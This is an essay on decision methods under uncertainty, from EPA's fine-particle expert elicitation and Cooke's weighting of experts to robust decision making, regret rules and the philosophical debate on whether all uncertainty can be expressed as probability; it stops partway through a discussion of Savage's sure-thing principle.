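For years, EPA's largest estimated benefits came from reducing fine particles (less than 2.5 micrometres across). Avoided deaths made up 85 to 95 percent of the dollar benefits in its main analyses of the Clean Air Act, so an error in the link between particles and deaths would outweigh almost everything else. According to EPA, a National Academies panel in 2002 doubted that the confidence intervals in published studies captured the real uncertainty about that link, and suggested asking experts.

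EPA tried the idea on five experts in 2003 and 2004, then ran a full study with a consulting firm. Industrial Economics' *Expanded Expert Judgment Assessment of the Concentration-Response Relationship Between PM2.5 Exposure* (2006) sets out the procedure:

1. The team spent more than a year writing the questions. It discussed them with scientists at a symposium and tried them out on EPA staff.
2. Researchers in the field nominated the experts, which limited the influence of EPA and its consultants on who took part. The twelve chosen were eight epidemiologists, three toxicologists and one specialist in medicine.
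3. The experts received a book of background papers and met for a workshop, where they discussed the evidence and learned how the process would work.
4. Each expert then sat through an interview of about eight hours. The interviewers began with the reasoning: how particles might kill, which studies deserved trust, what could have biased them, and how likely it was that the link was causal.
5. Only then did they ask for numbers. By what percentage would yearly deaths among American adults fall if the annual average of fine particles fell by 1 microgram per cubic metre? The expert chose the shape of the curve and gave the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles for its slope, adjusting them while software plotted the result.
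6. At a second workshop the experts saw everybody's answers without names and could revise their own in private. The team did not push for consensus. Four experts made changes, and only one of them altered any percentiles.

The medians ran from 0.7 to 1.6 percent. With roughly 2.4 million adult deaths a year in the United States at the time, that range is about 17,000 to 38,000 deaths a year. Ten experts put the probability of a causal link at 90 percent or more, and the other two gave 70 and 35 percent. Only one expert included a threshold below which particles are harmless, and he gave even odds that it exists.

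In almost every case, an expert's range was wider than the statistical margins in the most influential studies. Industrial Economics took this as a sign of success, and it was at least what the 2002 panel had hoped for. Removing any one expert changed the pooled result by no more than 8 percent. That stability is weaker evidence than it looks, because the experts drew on the same few long-running studies, and a flaw shared by those studies could mislead all twelve experts in the same way.

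The procedure also had a technical weakness. Seven experts gave a distribution that assumed the link was causal and stated their doubt separately, while five included it in the distribution, so the two groups' answers are not comparable. Suppose an expert thinks the effect has a 35 percent chance of existing and is 1 percent if it does. The expert's distribution would have a median of 1 percent in the first format, but a median of zero and a mean of 0.35 percent in the second.

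EPA commissioned six outside reviews of the study, and all six reviewers rated its quality as high (Mansfield and Patil, 2006, *Peer Review of Expert Elicitation*). But several thought the treatment of causality had confused the experts. One reviewer, Douglas Crawford-Brown, suspected that the experts had pictured high exposures when they stated their confidence in a causal link. Another, Warner North, wanted at least one well-known sceptic on the panel. Choosing experts by peer nomination protects a study from its sponsor's influence, but it can also leave out people whose views are unpopular in the field.

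According to Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, EPA used the results in dozens of regulatory analyses, including its 2006 and 2012 reviews of the national particle standards. In a January 2026 rule on combustion turbines, it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, saying its earlier figures had given "a false sense of precision". Axios' *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026) quotes an agency spokesperson saying that EPA still considers the health effects. The agency says it will resume putting a dollar value on them once its updated models are rigorous enough.

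Resources for the Future replied that EPA had reported ranges for decades, and that compliance costs are also uncertain but stay in the analysis as dollar figures. Even *Valuing the Benefits of Reducing Fine Particles* (The Regulatory Review, 2026), which argues that EPA had exaggerated the benefits, opposes leaving them out altogether. That seems right, because a blank in a sum of costs and benefits has the same effect as a zero, and ten of the twelve experts had given zero effect a probability of 10 percent or less. If the old figures were too precise, EPA should report a wider range.

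### Weighting experts by their record

The fine-particle study shows what careful experts believe, but not whether their 90 percent ranges contain the truth 90 percent of the time. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, devised a way to test this and to weight experts by the results. He described the method in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991).

Besides the questions of interest, each expert answers perhaps ten questions from the same field to which the analyst knows the answers and the expert does not. The expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, and for a well-calibrated expert the truth should land in them 5, 45, 45 and 5 percent of the time. If *p*ᵢ stands for these expected shares, *s*ᵢ for the actual shares and *N* for the number of questions, the analyst calculates

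*I* = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. The analyst finds it by comparing 2*NI* to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. A separate information score is higher for narrower distributions. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts whose calibration falls below a cut-off get no weight.

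Suppose two experts each answer ten questions, and the truth falls in the first expert's four intervals 1, 4, 5 and 0 times, for a calibration score of about 0.68. The second expert's counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, so six of the ten answers lie outside ranges that should have contained nine, and the score is about 0.002. Even if the overconfident second expert's information score is twice as high, the well-calibrated first expert gets nearly 200 times the weight.

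Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, examined 33 studies that had used the method since 2006. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 32 of them when both were scored on the same questions used to set Cooke's weights. That test is too easy, as the decision analyst Robert Clemen had objected in 2008. So Colson and Cooke also set the weights using 80 percent of the questions and scored both methods on the rest. Cooke's weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies on this second test.

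This is good evidence, although one of the people judging the method invented it. The advantage came from narrower distributions, and on the held-back questions the performance-weighted combinations were somewhat less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones. Someone who mainly fears missing an extreme outcome might therefore reasonably prefer equal weighting.

Test questions have to resemble the question of interest, which is easier to arrange in some fields than in others. An analyst could ask an air-pollution researcher to predict the results of a study about to be published. But skill at such predictions may be weak evidence of how well a person judges events that have never happened.

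### Two ways to pool probabilities

Whether or not the analyst tests the experts, somebody may have to turn their answers into one number. The Institute of Medicine committee noted that specialists still dispute how to do this, and even whether to question experts separately or in a group. Cooke's method uses linear pooling, which is a weighted average of the probabilities:

*P* = Σ *w*ᵢ*p*ᵢ

The weights *w*ᵢ add up to one. The formula is the same as the one for model averaging, with experts in place of models. The main alternative averages odds by multiplication. The odds of an event are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 75 percent is odds of 3. The geometric mean of the experts' odds is

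*O* = Π [*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)]^*w*ᵢ

and the pooled probability is *O*/(1 + *O*).

The two rules give similar answers for moderate probabilities but can give very different ones for small probabilities. If one expert puts the chance of a disaster at 1 in 10 and another at 1 in 100,000, linear pooling with equal weights gives about 1 in 20, a result almost completely determined by the higher estimate. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1 in 950. A policymaker could easily act on a 1 in 20 risk and ignore a 1 in 950 risk. Anyone who pools estimates of AI catastrophe faces the same choice between rules.

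The geometric rule is too sensitive to extreme answers. In the fine-particle study, twelve experts gave probabilities that the link is causal. At the higher of the two pollution levels, the plain average of their answers is 89.5 percent. One expert answered 100 percent, which is infinite odds, so the geometric mean of odds is 100 percent regardless of the other eleven answers. If that expert had answered 99.9 percent, the geometric mean would be 96.7 percent.

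The geometric rule handles new evidence consistently. If a new study makes everyone triple their odds, the rule gives the same answer whether the analyst pools before or after the tripling. Linear pooling generally doesn't. But linear pooling preserves sums. If a flood and a fire can't both happen, the pooled chance of one or the other equals the pooled chance of a flood plus the pooled chance of a fire. With the geometric rule, the answer can depend on whether the analyst asked about the two together or separately. No rule has every desirable property, so choosing one is a judgment, and reporting both results would at least show how much depends on that choice.

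An analyst can also refuse to pool estimates. EPA used to report side by side the numbers of deaths avoided under two leading epidemiological studies. According to Resources for the Future, it warned readers not to average the two estimates because nobody knew how likely each was to be right.

### What it is worth to find out

A decision maker can also wait and learn more, and value-of-information analysis estimates how much the added information would be worth. The Institute of Medicine committee explains this with the same company division, whose manager prefers a sure $500,000 to a 40 percent chance of $1 million.

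Now suppose the manager could learn in advance whether the event will happen. There is a 40 percent chance that the news is good, in which case the manager picks the risky project and earns $1 million. Otherwise the manager picks the safe one. The expected profit is

0.4 × $1,000,000 + 0.6 × $500,000 = $700,000

which is $200,000 more than before. That is the value of perfect information, and the manager should not pay more than this for any forecast. Regret, the shortfall from the best option for the future that actually arrives, gives the same figure. The safe project costs the manager $500,000 in missed profit if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so the expected regret is 0.4 × $500,000 = $200,000.

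Real forecasts are sometimes wrong. Suppose one is right 80 percent of the time, whether or not the event is going to happen. If the manager follows it, the expected profit is $600,000, so the forecast is worth $100,000. A forecast that is right 60 percent of the time is worth nothing. When it predicts the event, the probability rises only from 40 to 50 percent, and at 50 percent the risky project is no better than the safe one. The forecast gives the manager relevant information but does not raise the expected profit, which illustrates the Institute of Medicine committee's rule that information has no value if it cannot change the decision.

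This makes the analysis useful for choosing research. The committee cites a study of an EPA programme on chemicals that children are exposed to, which found that the value of toxicity tests also depended on what was known about exposure and the cost of controls. If children are rarely exposed to a chemical, or if removing it costs almost nothing, a toxicity test is unlikely to change what anyone does. Delay also matters, because the harm done while a regulator waits for results may exceed the cost of the research.

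In Appendix A, the Institute of Medicine committee also recommends value-of-information analysis for deep uncertainty, alongside scenarios. This is odd, because the calculation needs the 40 percent, and the committee doubted that experts could supply such a figure under deep uncertainty. In Chapter 5, the committee admits that many of the assumptions behind such calculations are "subjective and difficult to defend" in public, but it does not explain how to proceed without them.

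Deciding whether to do research may require less agreement than deciding what to do afterwards. The two advisers who put the chance of the event at 10 and 90 percent recommend opposite projects, yet both should value perfect information at $50,000, because each sees a 10 percent chance that the project they prefer will turn out $500,000 worse than the other. The value is higher for any probability between theirs and peaks at $250,000 at 50 percent. A study that would settle the matter for $40,000 is therefore worth buying at any probability from 10 to 90 percent, while no probability would justify buying one that costs $300,000.

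So an analyst can run the calculation across the full range of disputed probabilities and see whether the verdict on the research stays the same. This preserves part of the committee's recommendation. But if the advisers' estimates were 1 and 99 percent, the guaranteed value of the study would fall to $5,000, and the verdict on most studies would depend on which adviser one believed. The example also assumes that both advisers accept the payoffs and agree that the study would settle the question. People who disagree about the model often disagree about what a given result would show, and then they can't agree on the value of the study either.

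## Simulation across many futures: the tools for deep uncertainty

Research can't help with a decision if the results arrive after the deadline. During the BSE outbreak, British health officials kept vaccinating children rather than wait years for experiments on the vaccines, because diphtheria and whooping cough would almost certainly have returned in the meantime.

According to Sir Michael Rawlins, whom the Institute of Medicine committee quotes, scientists presumed that BSE had the same cause as scrapie, a disease of sheep, but nobody had confirmed this. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* records that in early 1988 a senior official at the agriculture ministry told colleagues that "we do not know" whether BSE could pass to people.

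Officials can sometimes choose a policy without agreeing on a probability, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that stopping the vaccines would certainly cause 1,000 deaths, and that continuing would cause 10,000 if the vaccines were infectious and none otherwise. Continuing then causes fewer deaths on average as long as the chance that the vaccines are infectious is below 10 percent. If one official puts that chance at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, both will want to continue. But if infectious vaccines would kill a million people, the threshold falls to 1 in 1,000, and the first official will want to stop while the second will still want to continue. In the real case, nobody knew whether the decision depended on such disagreements, because nobody knew what dose would make a child ill.

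The Institute of Medicine committee took its definition of deep uncertainty from *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), by Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. The definition has three parts: the model, the probabilities and the value of the outcomes. The vaccine case involved the first two, because the officials lacked a model of how BSE spread and therefore had no probabilities. They agreed on values, since everyone wanted fewer children to die.

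The committee gives little argument for its claim that expert elicitation is unlikely to help in such cases, but the vaccine case suggests one. An expert who thought BSE was scrapie in cattle would have put the risk to children very low, because people had eaten sheep for centuries with no known harm from scrapie. An expert who thought BSE was something new would not have had that reassurance, so averaging the two experts' probabilities would have produced a number that neither believed.

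The interviews would still have been useful, because they would have shown that the disagreement depended on scrapie, and therefore which experiment to start first. But they wouldn't have produced a figure that everyone accepted before the decision was due.

### Robust decision making step by step

A conventional analysis first gets people to agree on how likely each future is, then works out the best option. Robust decision making, which Lempert and his colleagues developed around 2000, reverses this order. Analysts start with the options and use a computer to find the conditions under which each would fail. People who disagree about the future may then be able to accept the same option for different reasons.

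The method has five steps, which analysts usually repeat several times:

1. The people involved in the decision list their options, their goals and the factors they are unsure about. Analysts build a simulation model that connects these.
2. Analysts give each uncertain factor a plausible range, without saying which values in the range are more likely. One value for every factor makes one future, and the computer draws hundreds or thousands of such combinations.
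3. The computer runs every option through every future and records how well it does, often as regret.
4. Analysts search the results for the conditions under which an option fails.
5. They change the options to deal with those failures, or add new ones, and run the simulation again.

Older forms of scenario planning used two or three written stories about the future, because people can't keep many more in mind. A computer can test far more, including awkward combinations that the planners wouldn't have thought of or wanted to discuss.

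Each run of the model in step 1 shows what an option would lead to if a particular set of assumptions held. The model is not used for forecasting, and nobody expects any single run to come true.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, illustrate the method with Robalino and Lempert's (2000) early study of climate policy, which compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for low-emission technology, and the two together. In the model, businesses chose between energy technologies with imperfect information about cost and performance, and learned from others that had already switched.

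Robalino and Lempert took ranges for the model's thirty uncertain inputs from published research and kept only combinations that reproduced the economic growth and energy use of the previous fifty years. A search algorithm then picked 1,611 futures that differed from one another as much as possible. All of them fitted the past, yet their emissions in the middle of the twenty-first century differed by up to a factor of ten.

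The subsidy on its own did consistently worse than the tax or the combination. The tax alone did better than the combination if climate damage was small, or if new technology spread about as smoothly as textbook economics assumes, but only slightly better. In the other cases the combination did better, often by a wide margin. So a government unsure about both climate damage and the spread of technology had a reason to choose the combination.

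Robalino and Lempert had reached this conclusion by varying only a few of the thirty inputs, so they had a computer search for counterexamples by varying the others. The search ran for most of the time they spent writing the paper and found none. This is good evidence about the model, but it can't show that the model includes everything that matters about climate policy.

### Scenario discovery

A minister needs a summary of the thousands of runs. Scenario discovery, the usual tool for step 4, looks for a short description of the futures in which an option fails. A common algorithm starts with all the runs and repeatedly removes a thin slice from one end of one factor's range, each time choosing the slice whose removal leaves the highest share of failures among the remaining runs. It stops when few runs are left, and the analyst then chooses which stage of the process to use.

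Two measures guide that choice. Coverage is the share of all failures that the description includes. Density is the share of the futures fitting the description in which the option fails. Suppose a city's water plan fails in 200 of 1,000 simulated futures:

| Description of the futures | Futures that fit | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand grows fast | 400 | 190 | 95% | 48% |
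| Demand grows fast and rainfall drops | 180 | 150 | 75% | 83% |
| Demand grows fast, rainfall drops and the new reservoir is late | 100 | 95 | 48% | 95% |

The top description covers nearly every failure but also includes 210 futures in which the plan works. Nearly all the futures covered by the bottom one are failures, but it misses more than half of the failures. Most planners would probably choose the middle one, which is short enough to remember and shows that they should worry about growth and drought together. Analysts also count the conditions in a description, since one with eight is hard to use even if it scores well on both measures.

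A density of 83 percent means that the plan failed in 83 percent of the runs in which demand grew fast and rainfall dropped. That figure is the probability of failure under those conditions only if the analyst drew the runs in proportion to how likely they are. Here the analyst chose the futures to cover the range of possibilities, so the percentage would have been different if the sample had included more severe droughts.

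### Regret and the worst case

Once the runs are in, somebody has to compare the options. Take a government that can leave a new hazard alone, control it moderately or control it strictly. Its losses, in billions of dollars, depend on whether the hazard turns out to be mild, medium or severe:

| Option | Mild | Medium | Severe | Worst loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 40 | 100 | 100 | 65 |
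| Moderate control | 10 | 15 | 50 | 50 | 15 |
| Strict control | 30 | 30 | 35 | 35 | 30 |

Regret is each loss minus the lowest loss in the same column. In the severe future, strict control has the lowest loss, 35, so the regret is 100 − 35 = 65 for no control and 50 − 35 = 15 for moderate control. Strict control has its largest regret, 30, in the mild future, where no control has a loss of 0.

A government that follows the minimax regret rule chooses moderate control, the option whose largest regret is smallest. If it wants to minimise its worst loss instead, it chooses strict control. Because neither rule uses probabilities, both can lead to odd choices. Compared with moderate control, strict control reduces the loss by 15 in the severe future but increases it by 20 in the mild one. A government that looks only at the worst loss would still choose strict control if the severe future were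 a one-in-a-million chance. Under minimax regret, it would choose moderate control over none even if the mild future were practically certain.

With probabilities, the government can compare expected losses:

| Chance of mild, medium and severe | No control | Moderate control | Strict control | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 15%, 5% | 11 | 12.75 | 30.25 | No control |
| One third each | 46.7 | 25 | 31.7 | Moderate |
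| 20%, 20%, 60% | 68 | 35 | 33 | Strict |

Each option is best under some set of probabilities, but the government may not need to know which set is right. Moderate control has the lowest expected loss whenever the chance of the severe future is between 17 and 50 percent, however the remaining probability is divided between the mild and medium futures. Strict control is best only if the severe future is more likely than not. Two advisers who put its chance at 20 and 45 percent would therefore both favor moderate control, and don't need to resolve their disagreement to make this decision. If their estimates were 5 and 60 percent, they would favor different options.

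### Adaptive plans

The table assumes that the government chooses once and never revises its choice. An adaptive plan sets out what to do now, what to watch, and what to do if it crosses a stated level, called a trigger. Robalino and Lempert's policies worked this way. Their carbon tax rose every year but dropped back to its starting rate if the world economy went into recession. Their subsidy ended permanently once the new technology had won a set share of the market, or had failed to win a smaller share after a set number of years.

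Suppose the government starts with moderate control, pays for monitoring, and switches to strict control if early signs of the severe future appear. This plan might lose 12, 20 and 38 in the three futures. Its largest regret would then be 12, lower than for any fixed option, and its worst loss would be 38, close to strict control's 35. The government would get most of the protection of strict control while avoiding the losses that strict control would cause in the mild future.

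This works only if the warning comes in time. If the severe future arrives without early signs, the plan loses 52, which is the loss from moderate control plus the cost of monitoring. Its largest regret rises to 17, and moderate control becomes the better choice again under minimax regret. Triggers suit slow hazards that are easy to measure, such as a falling reservoir. They are much less useful if the first clear sign of the hazard is the disaster itself. Somebody must also act on the trigger, perhaps decades later and under a different government.

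*Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) describes how seven American states used the method to find ways to reduce the risks to water supplies in the Colorado River Basin, with guidance on adjusting near-term measures as the future unfolds.

An adaptive plan for the BSE vaccines could have been simple. Officials could have continued vaccinating, started the experiments at once, had manufacturers buy new serum from countries without BSE, and agreed in advance on the result that would make them withdraw the old stock. The Institute of Medicine committee similarly advises decision makers facing deep uncertainty to decide with the science and judgment available, explain how they decided, and revisit the decision when more is known.

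### The lake study

Lempert and Collins (2007), in *Managing the Risk of Uncertain Threshold Responses*, tested these ideas against the alternatives on a simulated lake. A town gains from development that puts phosphorus into the lake. If the phosphorus concentration passes a threshold that the town does not know, the lake suddenly turns cloudy and may stay that way.

ENGS 199.20's *Lab 4* (2025), a university exercise that rebuilds the model, gives the equation. With the study's usual values, the concentration *X* changes from one year to the next by

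*X* next year = 0.2 × *X* this year + natural inflow + the town's pollution

and the lake's own sediment adds another 0.25 a year once *X* has reached the threshold. Natural inflow averages 0.1. Each unit of pollution is worth 1 to the town, and each year of cloudy water costs it 10.

In the exercise, evidence from nearby lakes suggests a threshold of about 0.8, though it could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. If the town trusts that evidence completely, its best plan is to allow 0.31 units of pollution immediately and let the amount grow slowly, keeping a safety margin below its latest estimate of the threshold. This plan is already adaptive, since the town keeps revising the estimate.

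The plan does well if the threshold is 0.9 but fails in the first year if it is 0.3. The lake starts at 0.125, so after a year the average concentration is 0.2 × 0.125 + 0.1 + 0.31 = 0.435, and the water turns cloudy. Stopping all pollution would not help, because natural inflow and sediment alone hold the lake at (0.1 + 0.25)/(1 − 0.2) = 0.44 on average, still above the threshold. The town learns little about the threshold until the concentration is close to it, when it may be too late to avoid crossing it.

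The exercise compares this plan with a very cautious one that starts with almost no pollution. The town's regret from choosing the bolder plan is 293 units of value over a century if the threshold is 0.3, while its regret from choosing the cautious plan is only 8 if the threshold is 0.9. These figures come from the exercise because ENGS 199.20 could not reproduce the original results exactly.

Lempert and Collins combined such regrets with a weight *z* for how far the town trusts its best evidence:

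score = *z* × (regret if the evidence is right) + (1 − *z*) × (regret in the worst case)

A lower score is better. Setting *z* to 1 maximises expected value on the town's best evidence, while setting it to 0 guards only against the worst case. With the exercise's figures, the two plans score the same when *z* is about 97 percent, so the town should choose the bolder plan only if it would bet at odds of at least 37 to 1 that its evidence is right.

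This trade of some performance for less dependence on assumptions was one of the study's three definitions of robustness. The others were performing acceptably across a wide range of futures and keeping options open. Lempert and Collins found that all three led to similar strategies, and that these captured the spirit of the precautionary principle, the idea that society should guard against serious harm without waiting for proof, while avoiding some of its shortcomings. They concluded that robust strategies could be preferable to the strategy with the highest expected value, but only if the uncertainty was deep enough and the town had a rich enough set of options.

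The agreement between the definitions is reassuring, since nobody has shown that one of them is correct. But the lake is a fairly easy case of deep uncertainty. Everybody in the town accepts the same equations and is unsure mainly about one number, so the Institute of Medicine committee could reasonably have called this parameter uncertainty. The result also depends heavily on the unequal stakes, with a possible regret of 293 on one side and 8 on the other. If caution had been nearly as bad as a ruined lake, the town's probabilities would have mattered much more.

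*The Lake Problem*, a short guide to this work, describes a 2003 study by Peterson and colleagues in which people who maximised expected value repeatedly made the lake collapse because they were unsure of the threshold. Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, later used the lake example to address disagreement between parties about what the problem is, which is closer to the hard cases.

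### Whether probability comes back in

The philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad examine robust satisficing, a rule that many users of these methods favour. The rule is to choose the option that does acceptably across the widest range of futures. Their main worry is that identifying the "widest" range requires some way of measuring ranges of futures, and that any such measure looks a lot like a probability.

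Counting the futures in which an option is acceptable gives the same ranking as treating all the futures as equally likely, so the ranking can depend on how the analyst divides them. Suppose the government's table has a fourth option, an emergency shutdown that loses 60 in the mild and medium futures and 10 in the severe one, and that a loss of up to 20 is acceptable. Moderate control is then acceptable in two of the three futures and the shutdown in one. If the analyst splits the severe future into three variants with the same losses, the shutdown is acceptable in three of the five futures and moderate control still in two. By this count the government should switch to the shutdown, although nobody has learned anything about the hazard.

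Mogensen and Thorstad report that Rosenhead and colleagues, among the founders of the approach, noted in 1972 that their measure of robustness was equivalent to giving every future the same probability and scoring each outcome as either acceptable or not.

Analysts can instead test options against many probability distributions, which is also common in robust decision making. In 1966 Martin Starr proposed choosing the option that is best under the largest share of all possible distributions. Of the government's original three options, moderate control is best under 74 percent of the distributions, strict control under 21 percent and no control under 5 percent. But if the analyst treats all the distributions as equally likely, the average probability of the severe future is exactly one third, which contradicts any claim that nobody could give that probability. The statistician Leonard Savage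 made this objection in general form decades ago.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a defence of the method. The objection assumes that one distribution in the set is correct and that people are unsure which. On another view, the evidence is too weak to support any single distribution, and the whole set is the right response to it. In that case, a measure of how much of the set favours an option isn't the probability of anything. There are other rules for choosing with a set of probabilities, but Mogensen and Thorstad think the usual ones give too much influence to one or two extreme members of the set.

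They aren't sure their own reply succeeds. Writers on deep uncertainty often say the probabilities are unknown, which suggests correct ones exist. The reply also fails if analysts count futures rather than distributions, because exactly one of the futures will happen.

A more practical answer is to stop counting futures. Lempert and colleagues wrote in 2006 that their method "does not determine the best strategy" and only shows decision makers the main trade-offs. An analyst can report that strict control is best only if the severe future is more likely than not, and leave the government to judge how likely that future is. That finding doesn't depend on how many severe futures the analyst simulated. The drawback is that the government no longer gets a recommendation, and if it came to the analyst because it couldn't judge the probability, it still has to make part of that judgment itself.

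Even then, someone has to decide which futures are plausible enough to include. If the analyst drops the severe future, the option with the smallest worst loss changes from strict control to moderate control. Leaving a future out has the same effect on the decision as giving it a probability of zero. Robust decision making therefore needs much less than a full probability distribution, but it still needs a judgment about which futures are too unlikely to consider.

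### Whether good enough is good enough

Starr looked for the option that is best under the most distributions, while users of robust decision making usually look for one that is acceptable in the most futures. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that a desire for robustness does not explain why they look for an acceptable option rather than the best one, so that choice needs its own defence.

The economist Herbert Simon introduced satisficing as a way to save effort. People search through options one at a time and stop at the first that is good enough, which is sensible for someone looking for a flat. It doesn't justify settling for a worse option when all the options have already been listed with their results.

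Mogensen and Thorstad find a better defence in voting theory, treating each probability distribution as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each voter names one favourite, so similar candidates can split the vote. Suppose 60 percent of voters want a carbon tax with a subsidy and 40 percent want the tax alone. If the ballot offers two versions of the subsidy and their supporters divide evenly, the tax alone wins with 40 percent to 30 percent for each version. Under approval voting, people vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so most supporters of one version would presumably vote for the other too. Vote splitting matters for policy because analysts can divide almost any option into as many versions as they like.

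The defence works only if the standard for "acceptable" stays the same whatever other options are on the list, and a standard based on regret does not. Adding the emergency shutdown as an option, with the government's original three futures, lowers the smallest loss in the severe future from 35 to 10. The largest regret of moderate control then rises from 15 to 40, while that of strict control stays at 30. A government following minimax regret would switch from moderate to strict control because of an option it does not intend to choose.

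Mogensen and Thorstad therefore recommend a fixed standard, such as a maximum loss. They add that a catastrophe that nothing could have prevented is still a catastrophe, even though regret would be zero. Lempert, Popper and Bankes had preferred regret because decision makers don't want to look foolish later for having passed over a better option. That describes many decision makers fairly well, but the fixed standard seems clearly better for extinction or anything close to it.

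Someone still has to choose the fixed standard, and that choice can change which policy does best. Moderate control does acceptably in the most futures if the government accepts losses of up to 20, but strict control does if it accepts losses of up to 40. Mogensen and Thorstad also concede that approval voting may not be the best voting method, and that other methods need no standard of acceptability.

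A track record cannot settle the matter yet either, at least for long-term policy, because the methods are recent and the decisions may take a century to play out. The experiments that Mogensen and Thorstad mention test how people use and perceive the tools, not the long-run results of their decisions. *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* argues that several methods for deep uncertainty are best understood as rules of thumb that suit a broad range of institutional decisions. This claim is more modest, and easier to defend, than the claim that robust satisficing is the correct standard of rational choice.

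### When no option is robust

In Appendix A, the Institute of Medicine committee lists some limits of these methods. Robust strategies tend to be cautious, because they have to do reasonably well even in the worst scenario, and full protection against that scenario may be wasteful. Analysts also need to be able to work out the outcome of each option in each future. Sometimes no option performs reasonably well across most plausible futures.

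This would happen to the government if it could not bear a loss above 30. In the severe future, every option in its table exceeds that limit except the emergency shutdown, which exceeds it in the other two futures. The adaptive plan also fails, because it loses 38 in the severe future. The government could look for a new option, accept a larger loss, or choose which future to leave itself exposed to. To choose that future, it would have to judge how likely each one is, or at least which one it would rather be wrong about.

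The vaccine decision was probably of this kind. Stopping was bad in almost every future, but continuing could have been worse if the vaccines had carried BSE and a small dose had been enough to infect a child. Officials who chose to continue were betting that the vaccines were safe.

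## Theory: whether all ignorance can be put as a probability

In the simplified vaccine example, an official who wants the fewest deaths and votes to continue vaccinating is acting as if the chance that the vaccines are infectious is below 10 percent, even if the official would refuse to name a figure. Economists and philosophers have argued for a century about what follows from this. Some hold that every sensible decision implies a probability, so all uncertainty can be expressed as probability. Others reply that a number inferred from a choice may not be based on any evidence.

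### Knight, Keynes and Ramsey

The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. A gambler can work out the odds of a die by reasoning, because the faces are alike. An insurer can count how many houses burn down each year. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can do neither and has to estimate, because there are too few similar cases to count. Knight proposed reserving "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't.

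Knight knew that the manufacturer might still put the chance of success at two in three. He wrote that such an estimate has the form of a probability, but that treating it as an objective one is misleading. He also accepted that the difference is a matter of degree, since nothing is completely unique. Someone could count how other factories fared after expanding, or how often this manufacturer's past judgments had been right. Cooke's test questions for experts formalize the second count.

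John Maynard Keynes went further in the same year. He saw probability as a logical relation between evidence and a conclusion, and he argued that the evidence often isn't enough to determine a number. Sometimes it isn't even enough to determine which of two things is more likely. Keynes thought that if the barometer is high but the clouds are black, rain may be neither more likely than no rain, less likely, nor equally likely, and a person going for a walk might as well decide on a whim whether to take an umbrella.

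The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey (1926), in *Truth and Probability*, replied that he could not perceive these logical relations. He suspected that nobody else could either, because people agree so little about them. Most people can estimate the chance of an everyday event, but nobody can say how probable "this is red" is given only "that is blue", although a purely logical relation should be easiest to see in such a simple case. Ramsey proposed studying degrees of belief instead, measured by how far a person is prepared to act on them.

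Ramsey wrote that some beliefs can be measured more accurately than others, and that the result depends partly on how they are measured. He saw no sharp line between beliefs that can be given a number and beliefs that cannot. His position is more modest than the one later writers built on his work, and fairly close to Knight's remark about degrees.

### The betting argument

Ramsey and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti both connected probability to betting. Suppose one ticket pays $100 if it rains tomorrow and another pays $100 if it doesn't. A person names a price for each ticket and agrees to buy or sell at that price. If both prices are $60, a bookmaker can sell the person both tickets for $120. Only one ticket pays out, so the person loses $20 whatever the weather. If the prices are $30 and $50, the bookmaker can buy both tickets for $80, and the person again loses $20. The person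 avoids a guaranteed loss only if the prices add up to $100, just as the probabilities of rain and no rain must add up to one.

The other rules of probability follow in the same way. Suppose a flood and a fire can't both happen, and someone prices a flood ticket at $10, a fire ticket at $20 and a ticket on either disaster at $40. A bookmaker sells that person the combined ticket for $40 and buys the other two from them for $30. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so the person loses $10.

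The argument assumes that people will name a single price at which they would either buy or sell. Someone who thinks the chance of rain is anywhere from 20 to 70 percent might refuse. They would buy the rain ticket for at most $20 and sell it for at least $70, and would buy the other ticket for at most $30 and sell it for at least $80. The bookmaker can then get at most $50 for the pair and has to pay at least $150 for it, so neither trade guarantees a profit. The betting argument therefore rules out prices that fit no probability, but it doesn't rule out a range.

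Defenders of single probabilities answer that many decisions can't be avoided, and the British officials did have to vaccinate or stop. But a forced choice shows only whether a person's probability is above or below some threshold. A government that chose moderate control in the last section's example might have put the chance of the severe future at 20 percent or at 45 percent. An observer could infer an exact figure only from a great many choices that were all consistent with one another.

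### Savage's theorem

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage set out rules for coherent choice. A person must be able to rank any two options, and the rankings must be consistent. Which of two events the person would rather bet on must not depend on the size of the prize. The most important rule in this dispute is the sure-thing principle, under which a choice between two options should depend only on the cases in which their results differ.

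Heal and Millner (2017), in *Uncertainty and Ambiguity in Environmental Economics*, explain the principle with a choice between two bets on a horse. If the horse wins, one bet gives you a trip to Paris and the other a trip to London. If it loses, both give you a trip to Rome as a consolation prize. If you choose the Paris bet, you should still choose it when the consolation prize changes to a trip to Los Angeles, because that prize is the same under both bets.

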